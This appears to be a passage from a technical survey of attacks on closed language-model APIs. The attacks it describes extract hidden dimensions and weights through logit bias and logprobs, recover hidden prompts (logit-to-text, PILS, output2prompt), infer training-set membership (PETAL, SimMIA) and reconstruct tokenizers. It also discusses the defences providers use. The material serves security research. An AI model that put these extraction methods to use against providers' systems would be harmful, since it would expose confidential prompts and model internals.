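OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team recovered W only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data.

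Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated a hidden dimension of 4,096, which is partly a guess. Developers usually choose powers of two, and faulty outputs can only raise the measured number, so about 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference. They also guessed that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with that hidden dimension do. This second guess is weaker, and it isn't much help in estimating the total size if the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

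Their attack also had to deal with an API that gave different answers to the same query. They suspected that OpenAI was running several copies of the model on different hardware. The gap between the logprobs of the two most likely tokens varied slightly from copy to copy, and biasing other tokens didn't change it. They left those two tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap to sort the results by copy. With four copies, this raised the number of queries for one full output from 25,000 to about 133,000.

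Once an attacker has d full outputs, each further one takes far fewer queries, because they need only about d of its values and can calculate the rest, as in the example with prompt C. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this reduces the queries per output from 20,000 to 800. Others could reuse the first d outputs, so only one person would have to pay for them.

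OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues' work. An API provider has several possible defenses, most of which Carlini and colleagues discuss. Forbidding customers to use logit bias and logprobs in the same request makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens stops the attack and still supports one of the main legitimate uses of logit bias. A provider can also mislead the attacker by adding fake dimensions to W and filling the matching entries of the hidden state with random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

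Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing logprobs would not be a sufficient defense, because bisection works without them. They thought removing logit bias would be effective, since nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it. There may still be no known way to do that, but an attacker can now roughly estimate the hidden dimension without logit bias.

### NightVision

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, introduced an attack called NightVision, which needs only the logprob of the token that the model actually chose. The attacker can't ask for the logprob of a particular token and has to wait until the model happens to pick it. So the attack looks for a set of tokens that the model picks at least once in response to each of many prompts:

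1. Search for prompts that make the next token as unpredictable as possible. Strings that mix scripts, emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols work well, probably because the model saw nothing like them in training.
2. Send each prompt up to a million times, and record each chosen token with its logprob.
3. Discard prompts and tokens until the remaining table has no gaps, so that every remaining token has a logprob for every remaining prompt.
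4. Find the point where the table's spectrum flattens out, much as in the earlier attacks, and round the result to a multiple of 128.

The table needs more than d tokens, so the attacker has to see many that the model rarely chooses. Raising the temperature to 2 makes these tokens more likely. In the three-token example, it raises the probability of "milk" from 0.090 to 0.186. It also preserves the low-rank structure, because it only divides every logit by the same number.

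Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, though they were exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The error averaged 9% on mixture-of-experts models but was between 49% and 64% on the hardest dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spectrum hadn't flattened even at the largest budget, so the estimate fell well short of the true 4,096. No model in the test had a hidden dimension above 4,096, and the attack would need even more samples for one that did.

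NightVision is already very expensive. It typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the attack with logit bias. At the standard price of $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, that would cost $40,000 before output tokens and any discounts. For GPT-6 Sol, at $2 per million, it would cost $800,000. Carlini and colleagues got exact answers for $1 to $800. Removing logit bias therefore made the information much more expensive to extract and less accurate, but didn't stop the leak completely.

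NightVision also estimates a model's depth (its number of layers) and its total number of parameters from response times. When a prompt is long and the answer is short, most of the time goes into reading the prompt, and this takes roughly

time ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt, and α and β are constants that the attacker fits to open models of known size. (This β has nothing to do with logit bias.) With the hidden dimension known, the attacker can solve for L and then estimate the parameter count. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, Ellis and colleagues report average errors of about 53%. The constants depend on hardware and software, and the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β from the others, so a closed model on unknown servers would be harder to measure.

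Ellis and colleagues describe another method, from Li (2026), that estimates a model's size without logprobs by measuring how many obscure facts the model can reproduce. Li reasons that a model must store such facts in its weights because it can't deduce them.

### What rounding gives away

Computers round numbers, and the pattern of rounding can reveal how a company runs its model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that 20 logprobs from a single API call are enough to identify the number format of the logits.

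BF16, a 16-bit format, can represent only multiples of 1/8 between 16 and 32. In FP32, a 32-bit format, neighbouring values in that range are only about 0.000002 apart. Converting logits of 20.5, 19.25 and 18.125 to logprobs subtracts the same constant from each. The logprobs may not be multiples of 1/8, but the gaps between them, 1.25 and 1.125, still are. An outsider can therefore test for BF16 logits by looking for a constant that, when added to every logprob, gives numbers BF16 can represent. If the logits were in FP32, almost certainly no constant would work for 20 logprobs at once.

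Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. This doesn't show which format the companies use for the weights.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that when a customer adds a logit bias, rounding can reveal the constant lost when logits are converted to logprobs. This is possible because the spacing between representable numbers doubles at every power of two. In FP32, the spacing is 2^−19 just below 32 and 2^−18 just above it.

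Their example has two tokens with logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the logprobs are identical. The attacker adds 2 to the first token and 4 + 3 · 2^−21 to the second:

- With logits of 30 and 28, the first token reaches 32. The second should be slightly higher, but the excess is less than half the spacing above 32 and rounds away. The two tokens tie, and the first wins if the system prefers it in a tie.
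- With logits of 29.875 and 27.875, the first token reaches 31.875. The second is slightly higher by the same amount, but here the spacing is finer, so the excess rounds up to 2^−19 and the second token wins.

An attacker who knows the approximate range of the logits can repeat such comparisons to recover two original logits exactly from at most 52 chosen tokens, without seeing any logprobs. Bisection gives the gaps between logits, so the attacker can then calculate all the others from a single original logit.

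Chen and Gong tested an extended version of the attack on the small open model Qwen3-0.6B through three programs for running language models: vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. It succeeded on all 128 inputs in each. The guarantee requires the logits to be identical each time the attacker sends the prompt. The varying outputs that Finlayson and colleagues got from OpenAI suggest that a busy commercial service may not meet that condition. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias is a simple defence. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every observed difference between such pairs and didn't change which token won under random biases.

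### What current APIs return

These attacks depend on logprobs, logit bias or both, and OpenAI's newest models offer less access to either than its older ones did. OpenAI's reference page still documents both settings but states that support differs between models, particularly for reasoning models.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return no logprobs. OpenAI lets customers turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so those models may still return logprobs when it is off.

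GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on November 17. Their entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) covers changes to how the API handles reasoning and instructions but doesn't mention logprobs, so it doesn't show whether the GPT-6 restrictions still apply.

It is less clear which models accept logit bias. It isn't on OpenAI's list of settings to remove when moving to GPT-6, but that doesn't prove that every model accepts it. Even if a reasoning model did, bisection might not work, because it assumes that the logits stay the same between queries. A reasoning model may write a different chain of thought each time, and the logits of its answer depend on that text.

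An API's output can also differ from its documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users compared results for several GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five logprobs per position. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one, but gave a server error when a user asked for two or more. Another user later successfully requested 20 from GPT-5.4, but not from GPT-5.4 mini. Nobody in the thread knew whether the limit was a policy or a bug. While it was in place, customers using those models had roughly the access that NightVision assumes.

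Google offered both logprobs and logit bias when Carlini and colleagues began their work, and Zhang and colleagues were still able to get logprobs for Gemini 2.0. According to OpenRouter, the temperature setting has no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so even an attacker with access to logprobs couldn't make rare tokens more common by raising the temperature to 2, as NightVision does.

### What customers lose

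Log-probabilities let attackers measure a closed model and also let customers identify it. Companies can change a model without announcing it, or serve a cheaper one under the same name. This is hard to detect from text alone because answers vary even when the model stays the same.

A model's image works as a signature. In the four-token example, the logit for "milk" always equals the logit for "tea" minus twice the logit for "coffee". If a customer receives logits of 2, 1, 1 and −1, they know a different matrix produced them, whatever the prompt was. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on successive training checkpoints of Pythia-70M. An output from one checkpoint fitted only that checkpoint's image, and not even the images of the checkpoints just before and after it.

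The signature can also narrow down what changed. If the outputs change but still fit the same image, the company may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model without touching W. If the image changes, W has changed, which suggests that the company retrained the whole model. An auditor could use the same test to catch a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence. A match would be strong evidence, but the company could avoid one by retraining the model slightly, so a failure to match would prove little.

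This test requires more than d logits for the same prompt, or more than d + 1 logprobs, which means thousands of values for a large model. In the example, logits for only two tokens would always fit some hidden state, so they would always pass. An API that returns 20 logprobs and no longer accepts logit bias doesn't provide enough data. A customer can still run simpler checks with 20 logprobs, such as sending the same prompt every week and comparing the results, or using Zhang and colleagues' method to see whether the number format has changed.

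Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the benefits of this openness outweigh the harm to companies, and recommended no change to the APIs. They argued that knowing the hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor build a better model. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning W, but they emphasised defences more because later attacks might recover more.

The case for openness is fairly strong if the only secrets at stake are one matrix and its width, but full outputs also help people copy a model's behaviour and recover hidden prompts, which weakens it. Finlayson and colleagues answer that these threats already existed and that their method only makes them cheaper. But restricting an API protects a company mostly by raising the cost of such attacks, as the difference between $800 and $800,000 suggests.

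## Inferring prompts and training data from log-probabilities or text alone

Withholding logprobs makes a closed model's weights far harder to measure, but it protects hidden prompts and training data less well. Researchers first attacked both using the model's next-token probabilities, and later got comparable results, at least by some measures, from text alone.

### One distribution: logit-to-text

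A single next-token distribution can contain information about much earlier parts of the prompt. Little of it is visible in the most likely tokens. After "She poured a cup of", for example, they show what the end of the sentence is about but very little about how the prompt began. To test whether the other tokens contain more, Morris and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the model's probabilities before and after. Far from the replaced word, the likely tokens hardly changed, but many bits still differed when the probabilities were written as 16-bit numbers. Most of this difference was in tokens that the model would almost never choose.

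Morris and colleagues' attack, logit-to-text, trains a second model, called an inverter, to guess a prompt from the probability distribution that the target model produced for it. The inverter uses T5, an older model with 222 million parameters, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. Llama-2 7B's distribution is a list of 32,000 numbers, but T5 expects a sequence of vectors with 768 entries each. The researchers therefore take the logarithms, cut the list into 42 pieces, and pass each piece through a small network. The encoder reads the result like a text of 42 tokens, and the decoder writes a guess at the prompt. The researchers trained the inverter on about 2.3 million prompts, each paired with its distribution.

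On prompts held out from training, the inverter recovered 27% with every character correct. It scored 59 on BLEU and 78 on token F1, two measures that run from 0 to 100 and give credit for partly correct wording.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Colombia", the guess is "What is the capital city of Colombia", and each word is one token. Six of the guess's seven words appear in the prompt, so its precision is 86%. All six of the prompt's words appear in the guess, so its recall is 100%. Token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 92%.

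BLEU also counts matching runs of words. In this guess, 6 of 7 single words match the prompt, as do 4 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 runs of four. The geometric mean of these shares gives a BLEU score of 49. (Guesses shorter than the original are penalized further.) One harmless extra word therefore lowers token F1 by 8 points and BLEU by 51. Token F1, however, ignores word order. If the prompt is "the dog bit the man", the guess "the man bit the dog" has a perfect token F1 but a BLEU of zero, because no run of three words matches.

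The inverter often recovered the form of a prompt but got the names wrong. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The inverter produced much the same question about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It also did worse on prompts unlike those in its training data, recovering 10.5% of a set of coding prompts and 6.3% of a set of conversational ones.

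On the plain version of Llama-2 7B, asking the model to reveal the prompt worked better than logit-to-text. The best of 20 handwritten requests recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly. On the chat version, which its developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests, none of these requests recovered any prompt exactly, while logit-to-text recovered 23.4%.

The inverter needs almost the whole distribution. When Morris and colleagues gave it the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, its guesses remained poor until they included nearly all 32,000 tokens. SODA, the gradient search by Skapars and colleagues, did almost as well with the top 100 logits as with all of them. But SODA had the model's weights and could test each guess, and the prompts in that experiment had at most three tokens. The inverter has to infer a much longer prompt from the probabilities alone.

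An attacker who can't see log-probabilities can still recover the full next-token distribution by bisection if the API lets users set a logit bias. This takes as many queries as the vocabulary size times the bits of precision, so 16-bit values for Llama-2 would take 512,000 queries per prompt. Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return nothing but text, generated at a temperature of zero. A company would also have to remove logit bias, because bisection works on temperature-zero text.

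### Many steps: PILS

Part of a prompt may appear only later in the model's answer, so an attacker who sees just the first next-token distribution can miss it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), which uses the distributions from many steps of the answer.

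For 32 steps of Llama 2, the full distributions would contain over a million numbers. PILS needs far fewer because the logits have only as many independent dimensions as the hidden state, which is 4,096 for Llama 2 7B. It works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of tokens, slightly larger than the hidden dimension.
2. At each step of the answer, record the logprobs of these tokens and subtract the logprob of one reference token, which removes the unknown constant.
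3. Pass each step's list through a small network and into a T5 inverter, which writes the prompt.

This compression loses no information as long as the chosen tokens' rows in the output matrix are independent enough. Some rows are nearly combinations of others, so Nazir and colleagues choose the tokens at random and add 100 extra.

In their threat model, the attacker gets the logprobs of the chosen tokens at every step of an answer to the hidden prompt, and can also run the same model on prompts of their own. At the time, an attacker could do this through OpenAI's API by combining logit bias, greedy decoding (always picking the most likely token) and the top token's logprob. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't return logprobs, so an attacker can't use that combination on them.

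The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly. The last column uses 64 steps for the chat model and 32 for the plain one.

| Target | Test prompts | Logit-to-text | PILS, 1 step | PILS, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Like the training data | 23.4 | 24.3 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Coding | 8.2 | 3.2 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Conversational | 6.6 | 1.5 | 13.0 |
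| Llama 2 | Like the training data | 26.6 | 27.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 | Coding | 10.5 | 9.1 | 48.1 |
| Llama 2 | Conversational | 6.3 | 4.1 | 35.4 |

With one step, PILS performs about as well as logit-to-text on familiar prompts and worse on unfamiliar ones, so its gains come from the extra steps. The logit-to-text results for the chat model are from a version tuned to that model. The extra steps probably help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts. In one case, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only after the target model had written "fear". An inverter trained on 16 steps improved when given 32, with its exact recovery of coding prompts to the chat model rising from 23.4% to 56.7%.

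PILS also needs fewer logprobs per prompt. Nazir and colleagues estimate that it would need about 4,600 per step for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while logit-to-text needs 100,277 for its single step. An attacker could therefore run PILS for 21 steps and still need fewer logprobs in total.

That comparison leaves out the training data, which would take about 150 billion logprobs to collect (2 million prompts, 16 steps each, 4,600 logprobs per step). Nazir and colleagues attacked open models, where getting logprobs takes only computing time, but an attacker on a closed model would have to extract them through the API.

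The attacker could instead train the inverter on an open model and use it on a different target, but the results are much worse. An inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat had a token F1 of 84 on that model, 47 on the 13B version and 38 on Mistral 7B. Hidden system prompts, the instructions a company places before the user's words, were also hard to recover. PILS reached BLEU scores of only 8 and 11 on two collections of them without further training.

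These scores don't measure an attacker's ability to check guesses using logprobs. Under this threat model, the attacker can send a guess to the target and compare its logprobs with those from the hidden prompt. In SODA's tests on very short prompts, every guess that matched on just the top two logits was correct.

### Text alone: output2prompt

Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter on text, with one answer per prompt. It reached a token F1 of 65 but recovered no prompts exactly. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, did much better by using 64 answers per prompt. Their attack, output2prompt, doesn't use logprobs or logit bias. It uses only ordinary questions, so filters that look for extraction attempts have nothing to detect.

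To recover a user's prompt, the attacker needs 64 different answers to it, sampled in the experiments at a temperature of 1.5. An outsider will rarely find that many published answers to the same prompt. System prompts are easier to recover because the attacker can ask the assistant questions. Four questions are enough. They request 16 short descriptions of the assistant, 16 questions a user could ask it, 16 situations in which it would be useful, and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT.

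The inverter is again T5, but its encoder reads each answer separately, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of answers rather than to its square. This makes it slightly less accurate. It recovered 21% of the chat model's prompts exactly, compared with 25% for an encoder that read all the answers together. Training took 30,000 prompts and four hours on one GPU, while logit-to-text used over 2 million prompts.

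On plain Llama-2 7B, output2prompt recovered 41% of prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 68 and a token F1 of 84. On the chat version, it recovered 21% exactly, with a BLEU of 57 and a token F1 of 80. Inferring prompts from text alone therefore worked better than using a full probability distribution on one model and nearly as well on the other.

This result shows that a company can't keep a prompt secret just by returning only text, if the attacker can collect enough of it. It doesn't show that text contains more information than logprobs, because output2prompt had 64 answers of up to 32 or 64 tokens each, while logit-to-text had the probabilities for one token. PILS, which uses logprobs from many steps, recovered more than either.

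Inverters that use text also transfer better between models. An output2prompt inverter trained on Llama-2 Chat had a token F1 of 61 on Mistral 7B, compared with 38 for PILS. Nazir and colleagues suspect that an inverter trained on logprobs can rely on quirks of one model, while one trained on text has to learn more general patterns. Exact recovery still fell to 7% on Mistral and 9% on GPT-3.5.

The high exact-match rates also depend on the test prompts resembling the training prompts. On two other collections, Zhang and colleagues report almost no exact matches before or after further training on a few samples. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* compared the attacks under harsher conditions, with 15,000 training prompts from each of several collections and one answer per user prompt. Output2prompt recovered an average of 4.0% of prompts exactly across eight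 collections, and logit-to-text recovered 0.05%. Neither recovered any of 500 system prompts exactly.

### When is a similar prompt good enough?

Zhang and colleagues argue that most attackers do not need to recover a prompt exactly. Someone who wants to copy an assistant only needs a prompt that makes a model behave in much the same way. They prefer cosine similarity as a measure. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, here multiplied by 100, is high when the texts have similar meanings.

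Output2prompt scored very well on cosine similarity, with 98 on synthetic system prompts and 90 on real ones from OpenAI's GPT Store, although its BLEU on the real ones was only 6. But cosine similarity can stay high despite large omissions. The inverter writes about 200 tokens whatever the length of the original. When the system prompts averaged 433 tokens, the recovered ones averaged 204, less than half the length, and the similarity was still 97.4.

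Even poor guesses can score high on cosine similarity. In Morris and colleagues' tests on plain Llama-2, GPT-4's guesses had a BLEU of 3 but a cosine similarity of 75. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting cosine similarity because it had become saturated.

Some instructions may leave no trace in the answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that acts as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", then becomes a futuristic technologist. An attacker who never types that word would recover only the instructions for the historian. Zhang and colleagues also warn that output2prompt may fail to reproduce worked examples in a prompt.

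Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, tried to recover similar prompts from much less text. Their method needs only five answers and no training, because an existing language model does the guessing. In the experiments this was GPT-3.5. The procedure resembles selective breeding:

1. Show the helper model the five answers and ask for five candidate prompts.
2. Generate an answer to each candidate and measure how many words it shares with each original answer. The candidate's score is halfway between its average and its best result.
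3. Ask the helper to describe how each candidate's answer differs from the originals, and to revise the candidate accordingly.
4. Keep the highest-scoring candidates and repeat for five rounds.

Using several answers helps to separate the prompt from details that the model added. When GPT-3.5 was given one answer to a request for start-up ideas, its guess at the prompt included "customer service" and "data analytics", neither of which was in the prompt, but it left them out when it was given five answers.

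The full search takes about 230 queries to the helper, with roughly 100,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens. That is a lot for one prompt, but output2prompt was trained on 1.92 million answers. On three sets of 100 prompts, the search's cosine similarity was on average 6.2% higher than output2prompt's for Llama-2 Chat and 10.9% higher for GPT-3.5. On system prompts, the search did better with five answers than output2prompt did with 64.

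Li and Klabjan measured only cosine similarity, so these results provide little evidence of exact recovery. The scores also depend heavily on the embedding model. On the mixed test set, the same method scored 90.1 with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2 with another.

A more practical test supports their view that similar prompts are useful. They recovered prompts from existing marketing plans, game designs and song lyrics, then used those prompts to write new texts of the same kinds on other subjects. College students preferred the new texts to ones written from standard templates in 19 of 21 votes on marketing plans, 16 of 21 on game designs and 31 of 42 on song lyrics. An attacker's failure to recover the exact prompt would therefore do little to protect a company from competitors copying its product.

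Zhang and colleagues object to this kind of attack because it depends on a helper model that the attacker doesn't control. The helper's developer could change it or train it to refuse such requests. An attacker could avoid this by running an open model, though the quality of the guesses would then depend on that model.

### Probabilities as evidence of training data

In membership inference, unlike prompt inversion, the attacker already has the text. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token in the training data, given the tokens before it, so a text with unusually high probability may have been part of that data.

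The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative logprob of the text's tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the average logprob is −0.61 and the perplexity is 1.84. If the middle probability is 0.1 instead, the perplexity rises to 3.68. The simplest attack classifies a text as training data if its perplexity is below a threshold.

A cliché has low perplexity whether or not the model was trained on it. More elaborate attacks try to correct for this. One divides the text's log-perplexity by its compressed size, and another compares its perplexity with that of slightly altered versions. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, because a text the model wasn't trained on probably contains a few unlikely words.

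The signal is usually weak because developers of large models train on each text only once or a few times. Researchers measure it by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher membership score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For Pythia-6.9B, an open model, plain perplexity had an AUC of 0.64 on Wikipedia passages and Min-K% had 0.66.

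### PETAL

A text-only API doesn't give the attacker the probabilities of a text's tokens. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate these probabilities from the tokens that the model generates. "Label-only" means that the attacker sees the chosen token but no probabilities.

Earlier label-only attacks altered the beginning of a text and measured how much the model's continuation changed, expecting it to change less for training data. He et al. found that this barely beats guessing on most data for large models. They also argue that long continuations are misleading because errors build up. If the text begins "Donald Trump is" and the model continues "Donald" with "Duck", the rest will be about a cartoon, even if the model was trained on the original text.

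Their attack, PETAL, therefore asks for only one token at a time and always returns to the real text:

1. Send the target every prefix of the text and record the next token it generates.
2. Use an embedding model to measure how similar in meaning each generated token is to the real one.
3. Convert each similarity into an estimated logprob.
4. Calculate the perplexity from these estimates and compare it with a threshold.

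The second step gives partial credit when the model's predicted word is similar to the real one. If the real text is "We all love Donald Duck", a model that continues "We all" with "like" has probably given "love" a higher probability than one that continues with "hate". Across Wikipedia passages, the average correlation between similarity and log-probability was 0.765.

For the third step, the attacker runs the text through an open surrogate model, GPT-2 XL, whose logprobs they can see. They fit a straight line relating similarity to logprob and apply it to the target. The lines were alike across four quite different models. For Pythia-2.8B, the slope was 3.68 and the intercept was −0.65. These numbers only make sense if similarity is also on a log scale, since otherwise an exact match would get a probability above 1. With a log scale, an exact match gets a probability of 0.52 and a similarity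 of 0.5 gets 0.04.

The surrogate affects the ranking because PETAL fits a separate line for each text. If every text shared one line, the conversion wouldn't change their order, and the attacker could skip it.

He and colleagues compared PETAL with five attacks that use logprobs and three older label-only attacks. The table gives AUCs, with the best result from each group. The first four rows use WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages, and the rest use MIMIR, which draws on the Pile, an open collection of training data.

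| Target and data | Plain perplexity | Best attack with logprobs | Best older label-only attack | PETAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| OPT-6.7B, Wikipedia | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA2-13B, Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Falcon-7B, Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Pile average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
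| Pythia-6.9B, Pile: GitHub code | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Pile: arXiv papers | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Pile: web pages | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

PETAL almost matches perplexity on most data, so withholding logprobs protects training data very little against this kind of attack. The main exception is arXiv, probably because scientific papers contain a lot of formatting code, and similarity in meaning poorly predicts the probability of a backslash or a bracket.

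Both attacks are weak, though. With the threshold set so that 1% of non-members are misclassified as members, PETAL detected 4.9% of the true members on Pythia's Wikipedia passages, and perplexity detected 6.2%. The Wikipedia benchmark may also overstate their performance, because its members are older than its non-members and an attack may partly detect when a passage was written. The Pile data avoids this problem by taking both groups from the same collection.

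PETAL also reached an AUC of 0.67 on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 0.61 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. For these closed models, He and colleagues had to infer from dates which passages were probably in the training data.

The attack needs one query per token. He et al. estimate that a text of 128 tokens costs $0.003 on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct if the attacker scores only the second half. They assume that skipping the first half cuts the cost by three quarters, but the saving is only about one quarter because tokens in the second half need the longest prefixes. The cost is therefore closer to $0.009.

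Whether a defence works can depend on the type of access an attack needs. MemGuard, an older defence, adds noise to the probabilities a model returns without changing which token is most likely. This can mislead an attack that uses the probabilities, but it doesn't affect PETAL, which doesn't need them.

### Does text-only access include the tokenizer?

PETAL splits a text into the target's tokens and compares them one by one with the target's output. He et al. describe an attacker who sees only generated tokens and don't list the tokenizer as a separate requirement. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, point out that such methods often need the target's tokenizer, which many companies keep private. They therefore classify PETAL as grey-box.

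Their own attack, SimMIA, works with ordinary words. For each word in the text, it samples 100 possible next words from the target and measures how similar they are to the real one. It then places several passages known not to be in the training data before the text and repeats the process. Scores tend to fall more for texts that were in the training data than for texts that were not.

On 32-word Wikipedia passages, SimMIA averaged an AUC of 0.72 across four models, compared with 0.64 for PETAL and 0.65 for perplexity. Some of this advantage may come from the added passages rather than from the sampled words. ReCaLL, which uses added passages with logprobs, reached 0.85. SimMIA also needs about 6,200 samples for a 32-word passage.

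*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses long continuations, which He and colleagues considered misleading. The attack samples many continuations of a text's opening and checks how much of the real continuation reappears in matching runs of words. One version keeps only the closest match, so a sample that diverges from the real text does little harm if another stays close to it. On Wikipedia passages, the attack reached an AUC of 0.64 against a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models such as GPT-4o were more resistant.

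All these attacks test for a particular passage. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) instead uses text outputs to test for a particular entity, which may fit privacy and copyright disputes better. Tong and colleagues look for evidence of the training data in the tokenizer.

The main methods compare as follows, with query budgets for one prompt or text and no allowance for training an inverter:

| Method | What the attacker observes | Query budget | Target's tokenizer | Aim |
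|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-to-text | All next-token probabilities at one step | 32,000 logprobs for Llama 2, or about 512,000 queries by bisection | Token IDs only | Exact prompt |
| PILS | Logprobs of fixed tokens over many steps | About 4,200 logprobs per step for Llama 2 7B | Token IDs only, unless the target changes | Exact prompt |
| output2prompt | 64 text outputs | 64 queries for a user prompt, 4 for a system prompt | Not needed | Mainly similar meaning |
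| Reverse prompt engineering | 5 text outputs | 5 outputs, plus about 230 queries to a helper | Not needed | Similar meaning |
| PETAL | One generated token per prefix | One query per token | Needed | Membership score |
| SimMIA | Sampled next words | About 200 samples per word | Not needed | Membership score |

Logit-to-text and PILS require the target's token IDs to keep the probabilities in a fixed order, but not the text each ID stands for, because the inverter learns from examples what each position means. The attacker needs the tokens' text only when moving a PILS inverter to a model with a different vocabulary, to match the tokens that the two models share. Llama 2 shares 24,184 of its 32,000 tokens with Mistral, but only 9,651 with Llama 3.

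All three trained inverters generate their guesses with T5's tokenizer, whichever tokenizer the target model uses. This can prevent them from recovering a prompt exactly. Li and Klabjan found that output2prompt sometimes produced an unknown-token marker, which they attribute to T5's smaller vocabulary. Suhail and colleagues aim for near-exact reconstruction with a different method, previous-token prediction.

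## What a tokenizer gives away and how unpublished ones are recovered

Some attacks, such as PETAL, need the model's tokenizer, which an attacker can download for most models. Anthropic hasn't published the tokenizers of its Claude models since Claude 3, and outsiders have tried to reconstruct them from streamed text and token counts.

### Which companies publish their tokenizers

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in the tiktoken library. *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026) documents the library's August 2026 release. The documentation of another library, *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, lists o200k_base, a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 series. Developers of open-weight models publish their tokenizers with the weights, and *tiktoken 3.7.1*, an independent library, includes those of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5. Google publishes a Gemini tokenizer even though Gemini is a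 closed model. As a result, *token-count 0.3.0*, an offline token counter, offers exact counts for OpenAI's models and Gemini but only estimates for Claude.

The tokenizer of OpenAI's newest models is less certain. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “tokenization”*, reported that OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether GPT-6 uses the GPT-5 tokenizer. The developer William Liu sent 31 test inputs to seven models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6. The token counts matched across all seven models for every input and totaled 44,794. Playcode's *real price of frontier models* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's counts match o200k_base.

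Anthropic published a tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2. For later models, it offers only the token-counting service described in the first section. Playcode used a similar service from xAI to count tokens for Grok 4.5.

Companies publish tokenizers mainly so that customers can check their bills. Customers also use them to estimate the cost of a request before sending it and to fit a document within the model's token limit. *measuring tokens*, a blog post about auditing such bills, argues that customers should count tokens on their own computers because they have no reason to trust the company's numbers.

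Anthropic charged the same price per token for Claude Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6 but changed the tokenizer, and said that the same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison found in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026) that one long prompt took 7,335 tokens instead of 5,039, or 1.46 times as many. Playcode estimates that a typical programming request costs about 32% more with the new tokenizer, though a sample of Chinese prose took almost the same number of tokens as before.

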